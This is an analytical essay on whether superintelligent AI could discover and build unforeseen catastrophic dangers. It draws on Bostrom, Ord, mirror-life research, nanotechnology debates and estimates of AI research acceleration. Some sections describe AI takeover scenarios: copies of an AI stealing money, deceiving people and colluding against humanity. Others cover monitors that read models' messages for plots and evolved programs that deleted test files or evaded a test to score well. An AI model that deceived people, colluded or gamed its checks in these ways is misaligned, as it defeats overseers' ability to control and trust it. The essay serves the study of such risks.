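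Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

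Besides an easy weapon, a black ball could be a technology that gives powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or one that tempts millions of people into slightly harmful acts that add up to a disaster. It could also cause a disaster by accident. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of lithium's two main isotopes would contribute to the reaction. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky they got this calculation wrong and not the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The test is also a small example of an unforeseen danger in a technology that its makers had studied for years.

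The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't imply the premise about undiscovered dangers, or follow from it. A black ball could be something people have already described, such as an engineered virus, once it becomes cheap enough for anyone to make. There could also be many undiscovered dangers in a world where existing governments would contain every one.

The urn also leaves out features of real invention that affect whether people can see a danger coming. The harm an invention does depends on how the world is organised and what protection exists when it arrives, so a ball with a fixed colour can't represent it fully. Inventors also often have some idea of what they are about to find, rather than drawing blindly. Bostrom admits this and suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together with elastic so that pulling out one drags others along. If the hints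 are good enough, people can add a danger to the list before anybody builds it.

The absence of a black ball so far is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose, to invent a number, that humanity has made 10,000 independent draws and none was black. By a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, one can then be 95% confident that the chance of a black ball is below about 3 in 10,000 per draw. But at a chance of 3 in 10,000, the probability of at least one black ball in the next 10,000 draws would be

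1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.95.

The record therefore shows that black balls are rare, but the chance of disaster over the same number of future draws could still be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. The record is even weaker evidence about inventions that would kill everyone, because if one had been drawn, nobody would be left to count the draws.

### What people could have named in 1920

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks the scientists would have missed most of the risks in his book. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s, and scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s.

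Novelists did better. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* (1914), drawing on the chemist Frederick Soddy's popular account of radioactivity, and Szilard had read the novel before his walk. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots kill almost all of humanity. A well-read person in 1920 could have named both nuclear weapons and a machine revolt as dangers.

It is less clear that this would have helped. Wells had also written about a Martian invasion, and little that anyone knew in 1920 would have justified ranking atomic bombs far above Martians. His bombs also burned for weeks, so someone who prepared for them would have prepared for a different weapon. We remember his success because we know how things turned out. A fair test of foresight would also count the dangers that writers imagined but that came to nothing.

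Scientists knew the mechanism of global warming before they saw it as a danger. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by several degrees, and he later wrote that a warmer climate would be pleasant for people in cold countries. According to Ord, the hypothesis began to win support in the 1960s, and people widely recognised the risk only in the 1980s.

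Nobody in 1920 could have named the damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer, because chemists did not develop these gases as refrigerants until the end of the decade. A danger can also go unnoticed after the technology exists. Governments had nuclear weapons from 1945, but scientists did not describe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, until 1982 and 1983.

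| Danger | First description | Wide recognition | Could someone have named it in 1920? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1914, in fiction | 1945 | Yes, but without a working mechanism |
| Global warming | 1896 | 1980s | The mechanism, but hardly as a danger |
| Ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons | 1974 | 1980s | No |
| Nuclear winter | 1982–83 | 1980s | No |
| Mirror bacteria | By 2010 | 2024, among specialists | Very unlikely |

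The last row is the most recent addition. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids, while most of their key sugars are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. The enzymes that break down foreign material and the receptors that alert the immune system depend on shape, so they often fail to recognise mirror-image molecules. The bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, but if it could survive on those, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance.

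Louis Pasteur demonstrated the handedness of molecules in 1848. In 2010 the journalist John Bohannon asked in *Wired* whether mirror-image cells might kill everyone, but the question attracted little attention. *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 by Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, warned against creating such organisms. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, the paper had 38 authors in nine countries and came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Several had seen a mirror organism as a long-term scientific goal, and changed their minds only when they analysed the danger themselves.

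This is better evidence for the premise than anything in Wells, because the people best placed to see the danger were trying to create mirror life, and much of the relevant biology had long been known. It is also a reason not to despair about human foresight, because the same people noticed the danger in time. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that mirror life does not yet exist and that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to 30 years. The danger is therefore still a prediction, but some scientists are already pushing to ban the research or restrict it heavily, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

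Mirror bacteria arguably belong to a known kind of danger, since every list of catastrophic risks already had an entry for engineered pathogens. But that entry was too broad to help much, because a planner who relied on it would probably have assumed that human immune systems would recognise the pathogen.

The historical record is also biased, whichever examples we choose, because it includes only the dangers that somebody eventually recognised. People kept finding new ones throughout the twentieth century, but the record cannot show directly how many remain. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord suggested that someone should plot the known risks by date of discovery to see whether humanity is running out of new ones, and said he saw no particular sign that it was. That seems right, but a plot with a dozen or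 so points could not show much either way.

### A century of discovery between 1925 and 1935

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, technologies and ideas of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. They expect AI to speed up research by about this much. In this scenario, physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb around 200 days later. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and Hiroshima is bombed three months later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

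MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that many of the major challenges of such a decade were "not even close to foreseeable in advance", even for someone who tried hard to predict them. The dates in the table support a weaker claim. In 1925 a diligent person could have listed atomic bombs and warming from carbon dioxide, but not nuclear winter, ozone loss or mirror bacteria. They also could not have known which of the listed dangers would matter.

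The thought experiment shows that faster invention could leave people unprepared for more dangers even if the number of undiscovered dangers stayed the same. People took about ninety years to get from Arrhenius's calculation to a wide recognition of global warming, and about fourteen to get from the article in *Wired* to the warning in *Science*. Those delays did little harm because the dangers also developed slowly. If machines speed up invention tenfold but people still take as long to notice what is wrong with an invention, dangers of the kind that people used to recognise in time would start to arrive before they were noticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly this mismatch, which they compare to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

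### The numbers people have given

For a planner, the probability of an unforeseen catastrophe is more useful than the number of undiscovered dangers, and some authors have estimated it. In the best-known estimate, Ord puts the chance that an unforeseen human-made danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. He gives engineered pandemics the same figure, unaligned AI 1 in 10, nuclear war 1 in 1,000, and all existential risks together 1 in 6.

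Ord could use data to limit the natural part of the total. As he explained to Wiblin and colleagues, our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower, and Ord concludes from the record that it is below about one in 2,000 per century. This limit includes undiscovered natural hazards, because a hazard can kill people whether or not they know about it, but it excludes new technologies, which have no such record. Almost all the undiscovered danger large enough to worry about must therefore come from things people have yet to make or do.

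For these, Ord relied on his own judgement after years of study. He asks readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, and says each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds even that range surprisingly narrow and thinks people may have to remain unsure of the order of magnitude. He is also surprised that Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war, although he has no firm view on whether it is too high. A reader of Aird's post added that nobody can check the accuracy of such figures because the events are too few and too far away.

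Other critics think Ord overrates the dangers he names. If about 7,000 survivors could keep humanity going, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to cause extinction by itself. An unforeseen danger would have to kill as many, or ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Anyone who rejects Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics on this ground has a similar reason to doubt his 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers. The objection is weaker against lower thresholds, such as Bostrom's, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

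Ord's figure also doesn't quite measure the risk from dangers a superintelligence might invent. If a superintelligence invented an unheard-of weapon and used it, the result would presumably count under unaligned AI. If people used the weapon, the category is less clear because, as Aird points out, Ord does not say whether his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI includes the misuse of obedient systems. A planner who added the two estimates would therefore be combining categories with no clear boundary between them.

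*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, puts the chance that "unknown consequences" end civilisation or humanity within a hundred years at 0.1%. That is about a thirtieth of Ord's figure, but twenty times what the report gives for nuclear war and ten times what it gives for synthetic biology. Among the risks it puts numbers on, only AI could be larger, at 0 to 10%. There were hardly any earlier estimates to draw on, so the 0.1% too is best read as Pamlin and Armstrong's own judgement. When Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed the published figures in 2018, they found no other source that considered unknown risks.

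The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a less direct estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, to make forecasts alone and then debate them in teams. They estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 from each of AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural causes, and separately from any cause. The superforecasters' median for any cause was 1%, while their medians for the named causes add up to a little under 0.5%. The experts' median for any cause was 6%, and their medians for the named causes add up to about 4.6%. The difference is roughly half a percentage point for the superforecasters and 1.4 points for the experts.

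These remainders include dangers that people have described but the organisers did not ask about, such as climate change and nanotechnology, so they are not the forecasters' estimates of unforeseen dangers. Subtracting medians is also unreliable because they do not have to add up, especially when specialists in different subjects supply them. For catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, the experts' medians were 12% for AI, 8% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pathogens. These add up to 23%, more than the experts' 20% for all causes together, so the same subtraction would give unforeseen catastrophes a negative probability.

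Michael Dickens, who writes about existential risk, thinks that most people still give unknown dangers too little weight. Ord's table gives low probabilities to natural risks, which have existed throughout history, higher ones to risks that appeared in the twentieth century, and the highest to risks from technologies that do not exist yet. If the trend continues, Dickens argues, undiscovered dangers may be worse than the ones in the table. He distinguishes undiscovered dangers that are already possible, as nuclear winter was before 1982, from those that depend on a future technology. Thinking harder may reveal the first kind, but probably not the second.

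Dickens gives his own argument no more than even odds of being right, and he raises several objections to it. One is that AI could matter more than any unknown technology, because it could determine who controls the future. Another is that people may put more effort into safety before the new dangers arrive, which he reports was Ord's main reason for not choosing a higher figure. A third is that existing lists may already cover every danger in broad outline. To test this, he tried to classify every way humanity could end, but gave up after about a dozen categories, such as molecules that disable the machinery of cells. The categories were too broad to explain where a danger would come from, and a more detailed classification would probably have been too large to finish.

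The most damaging objection is that the trend may come from ignorance. Asteroids look unlikely to destroy humanity because astronomers have counted them and people have survived them for 2,000 centuries. Without that record, somebody might have given them a much higher probability. Newer dangers have no record that could lower their estimates, so they would tend to look worse even if they were not. Dickens replies that nuclear war has come close more than once and that most of history is a poor guide to a world with modern technology. This is a good reason to take the recent dangers seriously, but the trend is still based mostly on Ord's judgements, so extending it can only show what he would probably estimate next.

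### Estimating what a record has missed

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed without expert judgement about the missing part. They estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking.

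Suppose that a safety agency keeps a register of 40 laboratory incidents. Six kinds of incident recur, with 12, 7, 5, 2, 2 and 2 cases, which makes 30. Each of the other 10 incidents is the only one of its kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is

10/40 = 0.25.

To see why this works, take any incident out of the register and check whether the remaining 39 include another of its kind. For 10 of the 40 they do not, so each of those would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 39. If the incidents are independent and their causes stay the same, the next one is in almost the same position as the one taken out. In symbols, let p_i be the chance that an incident is of kind i, N the number of incidents and n₁ the number of kinds seen once. Then the expected value of n₁/N is the sum over all kinds of

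p_i × (1 − p_i)^(N−1),

which is exactly the chance that one incident is of a kind missing from the N − 1 others.

The 25% estimate measures only how often new kinds of incident will turn up. It doesn't measure how harmful the unseen kinds are or how many exist, which could be five or five thousand. The estimate also depends on how the agency sorts its incidents. If an official regrouped the ten single cases into five pairs, no kind would have occurred exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero. The method is useless for a list of catastrophic dangers such as Ord's, because each danger appears on the list once and the formula gives 100% however many dangers remain undiscovered.

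A superintelligence creates a more serious difficulty because it would not search as people do. The 40 incidents reflect what human researchers find interesting, what they can afford and which experiments they think of. Suppose the 16 known kinds account for 75% of incidents in human laboratories. They might account for only 10% of the incidents caused by a machine that tried molecules no chemist would think of, but 99% of those caused by a machine that mostly refined existing methods. The register fits both machines equally well, and making it longer would not help, because even 40,000 human incidents would measure only the human rate.

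Someone who has fished a lake with a coarse net is in the same position, since the catch is a good guide to what that net will bring up tomorrow but not to what a finer net would. The rule of three has this weakness too, because it assumes that whoever made the past draws from Bostrom's urn will also make the future ones. Estimating how often a machine's discoveries would be new to people would require a record of what machines have discovered.

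## Whether a newly invented danger could be built and used

A machine's discovery harms nobody until a person or the machine itself turns it into something that works. The argument's fourth premise is that this could happen, and the dispute is mostly about how much of the work is thinking. People who expect a superintelligence to build new weapons quickly believe that thought can replace most experiments. Their critics believe that work in the physical world limits how fast this can happen.

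### From an idea to a working weapon

The atomic bomb shows that some steps in making a weapon can be much harder than others. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction on a single walk. A design took longer, because nobody could work out how neutrons behave in uranium or plutonium without measuring it. Physicists were so sure the uranium bomb would work that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one, although they did test the more complicated plutonium design. But they could not do without enriched uranium and plutonium, and the factories that made them took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the designers worked, took about 4 per cent.

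| Step | What better thinking can replace | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Almost everything, if existing observations contain the answer | New observations, if they do not |
| Design | Trial and error, where scientists know the physics well enough to simulate it | Measurements of materials or organisms that nobody has studied |
| Test | Redundant or badly chosen experiments | Trials where simulations are unreliable, and the time a process takes |
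| Production at scale | Wasteful methods and unnecessary parts | Materials, energy, machines and construction time |

A danger that copies itself largely avoids the last step. Whoever releases a pathogen needs only a small first batch, which is one reason engineered germs and self-replicating machines appear so often among feared inventions. Testing them is no easier, and may be harder, because a laboratory trial cannot reliably show how something will spread through a whole population.

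### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most explicit calculation suggesting that progress could be fast. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they observed that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run such models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AIs doing research by 25 every year.

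Extra researchers bring diminishing returns, because they duplicate one another's work and because people tend to find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. To make progress ten times faster, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which over ten years is another factor of 1.4^10, or about 29. Multiplying the two gives a little over 600. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, which comes to about ten-million-fold in a decade. (Their text elsewhere gives ten billion, but the lower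 figure is already far more than they need.)

Research also needs laboratories, so MacAskill and Moorhouse treat research effort as roughly 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment. If the physical part did not grow, thinking would have to increase about 7,400-fold under their formula, which they round up to 10,000. In the conservative scenario, thinking still increases by a thousand times that amount.

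This margin depends on the formula's assumption that thinking can substitute for laboratories without limit. If that were true, a single laboratory with enough thinkers could produce progress at any speed. But if each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before, extra thinkers eventually have nothing useful to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which returns fall off much more steeply, and concede in a footnote that their case is then no longer clear.

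Even if they are right, the estimate is an average over all fields. They point out that a century of progress in a decade could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology, with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics. The figure therefore cannot be used to predict whether any particular weapon would be ready in ten years.

For production at scale, they rely on robots that build factories and more robots. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year would pay for itself in under six months. In their example, factories take two years to copy themselves, and the stock doubles about every two and a half years. Growth at that rate would transform an economy, but it would leave everyone else time to notice. They think growth could eventually become much faster, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than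 a week. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they hold for machines.

### "We'd Lose"

Yudkowsky and Soares make a starker case for speed in *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of their book. They argue that a superintelligence could draw on science that humans have not reached, think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself within minutes. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their comparison of humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military".

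The comparison assumes the fourth premise rather than supporting it, because the modern army arrives with its weapons already made. An officer who travelled back to 1825 with only his knowledge might win eventually, but he would have to wait for better steel, machine tools and explosives before he had even one machine gun.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that faster thinking would speed up only part of the work. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 72 minutes. The whole trip is then only two and a half times as fast, because the other hour is unchanged. A civilisation of very fast thinkers would likewise spend most of its time waiting for experimental results.

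They then list ways to shorten the wait. A better thinker may see that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several and separate the results afterwards. It can build faster laboratory equipment, or skip the test by designing a device that will work whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people clearing such bottlenecks. It finished two years early, after improved methods let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years, but it still took 13 years.

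Their other example is Einstein. They write that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, the eclipse of 1919, and that the wait held nothing up because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. That count has to start in 1911, when Einstein calculated how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight and got half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 by thinking further, without any eclipse measurement, which supports their argument. But even Einstein had the wrong number for four years, and anything built on it would have been off by a factor of two. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but nobody has a way to measure how many fewer, and so how much testing it could safely skip.

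### Limits outside the machine

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, sometimes only after firms reorganise and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they find that diffusion is slow wherever mistakes endanger people. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan thinks that even AI able to improve itself would be no exception.

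One limit is that developers can learn some things only once a product is in use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra divides this into two delays: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects while a product still has faults. *Lab vs. Life* compares two AI systems to show the effect. AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after three hours of play against itself, while the development behind Waymo's self-driving cars goes back 20 years, with painstaking road trials at each stage.

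Some of these limits would hardly slow a weapon down, because it needs only one willing user and no cooperation from its victims. Self-driving cars need regulators, insurers and millions of willing passengers, and electricity spread slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories. The need to learn from trials, however, does apply to weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, and spent years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with them. It may have failed because making weapons depends on practical skill that no adviser can supply, or because it made errors that a good enough adviser would have caught.

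*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, argues more generally that markets, societies and ecosystems respond to whatever anyone does to them, and that no amount of intelligence provides a shortcut to predicting some of their behaviour. A machine that tried to steer civilisation would therefore face much the same uncertainty as human planners. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control the world in detail, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could wreck the world, because causing destruction does not require predicting every effect.

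### Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

Molecular nanotechnology has been debated longer than any other invention proposed for a superintelligence. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that scientists could redesign proteins to position reactive molecules with atomic precision. He expected several generations of such machines to lead to very general ones, according to *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* from the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into chosen patterns and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out detailed designs with stiff parts made of materials such as diamond.

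Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. *Molecular assembler*, an encyclopedia article, names his two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a machine would need many manipulators to control all the atoms in a reaction, and manipulators made of atoms would not fit. The "sticky fingers" problem is that atoms would bond to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler and his co-workers replied that their designs did not need a separate finger for each atom. Living cells already guide molecules into place with ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

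The two men argued again in print in 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water and could not make the hard, dry materials that Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that he was proposing machinery, not enzymes. They also disagreed about what Drexler had originally claimed. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler said that he had never thought assemblers could build everything, and that Smalley had attacked a version of the proposal that required impossible devices. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that Drexler considers his analysis of mobile assemblers more uncertain than his analysis of a more limited technology, in which machines make products to atomic precision.

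Most later critics did not call the idea impossible. The physicist Richard Jones argued that rigid miniature machinery is a poor design because heat shakes everything at this scale and surfaces stick together, whereas the soft machinery of cells uses both effects. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and called for experiments. Twenty years later nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, which is some evidence that it is hard, though few laboratories have tried.

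In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the remaining obstacles as mostly solvable by thinking. They point out that algae are already solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and that evolution found them by blind trial. They guess that a superintelligence could design something better and would not need long to test it. Living things prove that some self-copying molecular machines are possible, but not that Drexler's diamond ones are, or that a designer could get from the biological kind to the diamond kind without years of failed attempts. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler (2024) is more hopeful than he used to be about reaching advanced nanotechnology through biology, because AI now helps people design proteins.

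Nanotechnology is also a danger people have already described. They have had the idea for over forty years and parts of a design for over thirty, but they still can't build it. A superintelligence that contributed only ideas would add little here. If the dangers nobody has thought of are similar, the main question about a new one will be who can test and make it.

### What automated AI research can and cannot show

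AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research their systems do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

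AI agents did less well in an outside test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave them research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that researchers still have very little empirical understanding of what happens when AI automates its own development, including how much the need for slow, large experiments might limit it.

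Most AI research takes place inside computers, where a failed test wastes little and the next can start at once, but some parts are slower. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) estimates that one round of improvement can take seconds for the software that surrounds a model, months for better training methods and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The quick rounds cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so their gains would probably run out soon if the slower parts did not improve. Testing a new material or organism in a laboratory is more like developing those machines than writing software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that robots, factories and infrastructure also take time to build.

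Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds it quite plausible that automated research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts. It objects to the further claim that those systems would build nanotechnology within a couple of years, because hardly anyone has studied how hard such things are to build. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, specify the number of AI workers and their thinking speed, and estimate how long they would take to build it. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could do it in a few years, smarter ones surely could too. Such studies need a named technology, so they cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of. But a dozen of them would give planners some idea of the currently unknown time it usually takes to get from design to use.

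### Defenders with comparable AI

The cavalry comparison involves only two sides, but Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence exists there could be billions of capable AI agents, many of them working for people who want to stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal, and that they might make a deal among themselves that leaves humanity out. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think and need not be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. The collusion objection is also much weaker when the attacker is a person with an obedient AI, because the defenders' AIs could then be obedient too.

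Even with loyal machines, defenders would still have to carry out the slow steps. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Better thinking could have saved at most two days of design, and the rest of the year went on trials, manufacturing and approval. A defender has to identify the danger, make something safe and get it to almost everyone, while an attacker can ignore side effects and permits. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may therefore slow defence more than attack, which makes them less reassuring.

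On the other hand, defenders would probably have more computers, money and laboratories, and an attacker who needs test sites or large factories may be discovered before the weapon is ready. AI comparable to the attacker's should help defenders most against dangers that take a lot of building, and least against something that spreads by itself after a small release. Against that kind of danger, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest protections such as germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in buildings and stocks of protective equipment, but somebody has to install or store these beforehand.

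### Overpowering humanity with known means

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) observes that catastrophic scenarios typically require a superintelligence to gain technological supremacy through inventions such as advanced nanotechnology. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, drops this requirement in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), where he assumes AI systems that are only about as capable as people and that want to take control.

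He first points out that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn or steal money online, and could pay, persuade or deceive people into doing physical work for them. Once they controlled a site that had enough computers and that people could not easily shut down, they could build up their strength from there. Human criminals, companies or rebels have already done each of these things.

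The number of copies is uncertain because it comes from forecasts of how much computing such a system would take to train and run. The copies would start out in data centres that people own and can switch off, and they would have to cooperate in secret. Kraus suggests that cheap AI models could read the messages and memories of more capable ones for signs of a plot, which would make secrecy harder. These are real obstacles, but a machine could overcome all of them without discovering new physics or chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, writing that their case does not depend on nanotechnology.

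Karnofsky's scenario therefore gives even readers who think new weapons would take decades to build a reason to fear AI. But it doesn't show that existing lists of dangers are incomplete, because they already include an AI takeover by theft, bribery and ordinary weapons.

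## What present AI systems have found that people had not foreseen

The argument's second premise is that a superintelligence would make new discoveries, although an AI takeover by ordinary means would not need any. Nobody can test this premise directly because no superintelligence exists. The nearest evidence comes from weaker systems whose results surprised the people who built or used them. Because a surprise can mean many things, it helps to ask the same four questions about every case.

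1. Was the result new to people, or had somebody already found it?
2. Had anyone foreseen that kind of result, even if not this particular one?
3. Could experts understand it afterwards?
4. Did harm follow, or did the result only make harm possible?

A planner can list a kind of danger without knowing its details, so for a list of dangers it matters most whether anyone foresaw the kind of result. A result fits the weaker reading of the listing premise if experts could understand it afterwards, and would support the stronger reading if they could not.

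### Go and digital evolution

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked so odd that some commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had been trained on human games, and it estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play that move. It won the game, and professionals later came to understand the move and play similar ones. Two games later Lee found a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely, and he won.

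Move 37 was new to expert practice, but it was always a legal move. People had also foreseen that a strong program would play moves they had not considered, since Wiener made the point about checkers in 1960. Move 37 therefore shows that a machine can find value in an option that experts dismiss, but not that it can find an option nobody could have listed.

Much simpler systems have produced stranger results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures. The software has no understanding of the task. It makes randomly altered copies of a candidate, usually scores them with a formula the researcher wrote, and breeds from the best.

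In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, so he scored them by their average speed over the ground. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another experiment, researchers evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each one by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare, the test gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its competitors. An evolved player of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe won many games by making moves very far away on an unlimited board, because the opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent the board.

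These tricks were new to the researchers, although Wiener had already described the general problem of a machine that scores well while defeating the purpose of the score. The researchers could nearly always explain what had happened, and the harm rarely went beyond lost files and spoiled experiments. Lehman and colleagues warn that people who have heard the explanation tend to overestimate how easily they could have predicted the result.

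Understanding one surprise did not always prevent the next. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's unchanging inputs. He then gave the test the same varied inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. A later fix solved the problem by comparing each organism with its ancestors as it ran.

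If blind trial and error can find what experts overlook, a far more capable search presumably could too. But the collection was selected for the best stories, so it can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen. Several of the surprises also depended on programming errors in simulated physics, which real physics doesn't have. The evidence applies better to things people design, such as software, financial rules and safety tests.

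### Toxic molecules and redesigned proteins

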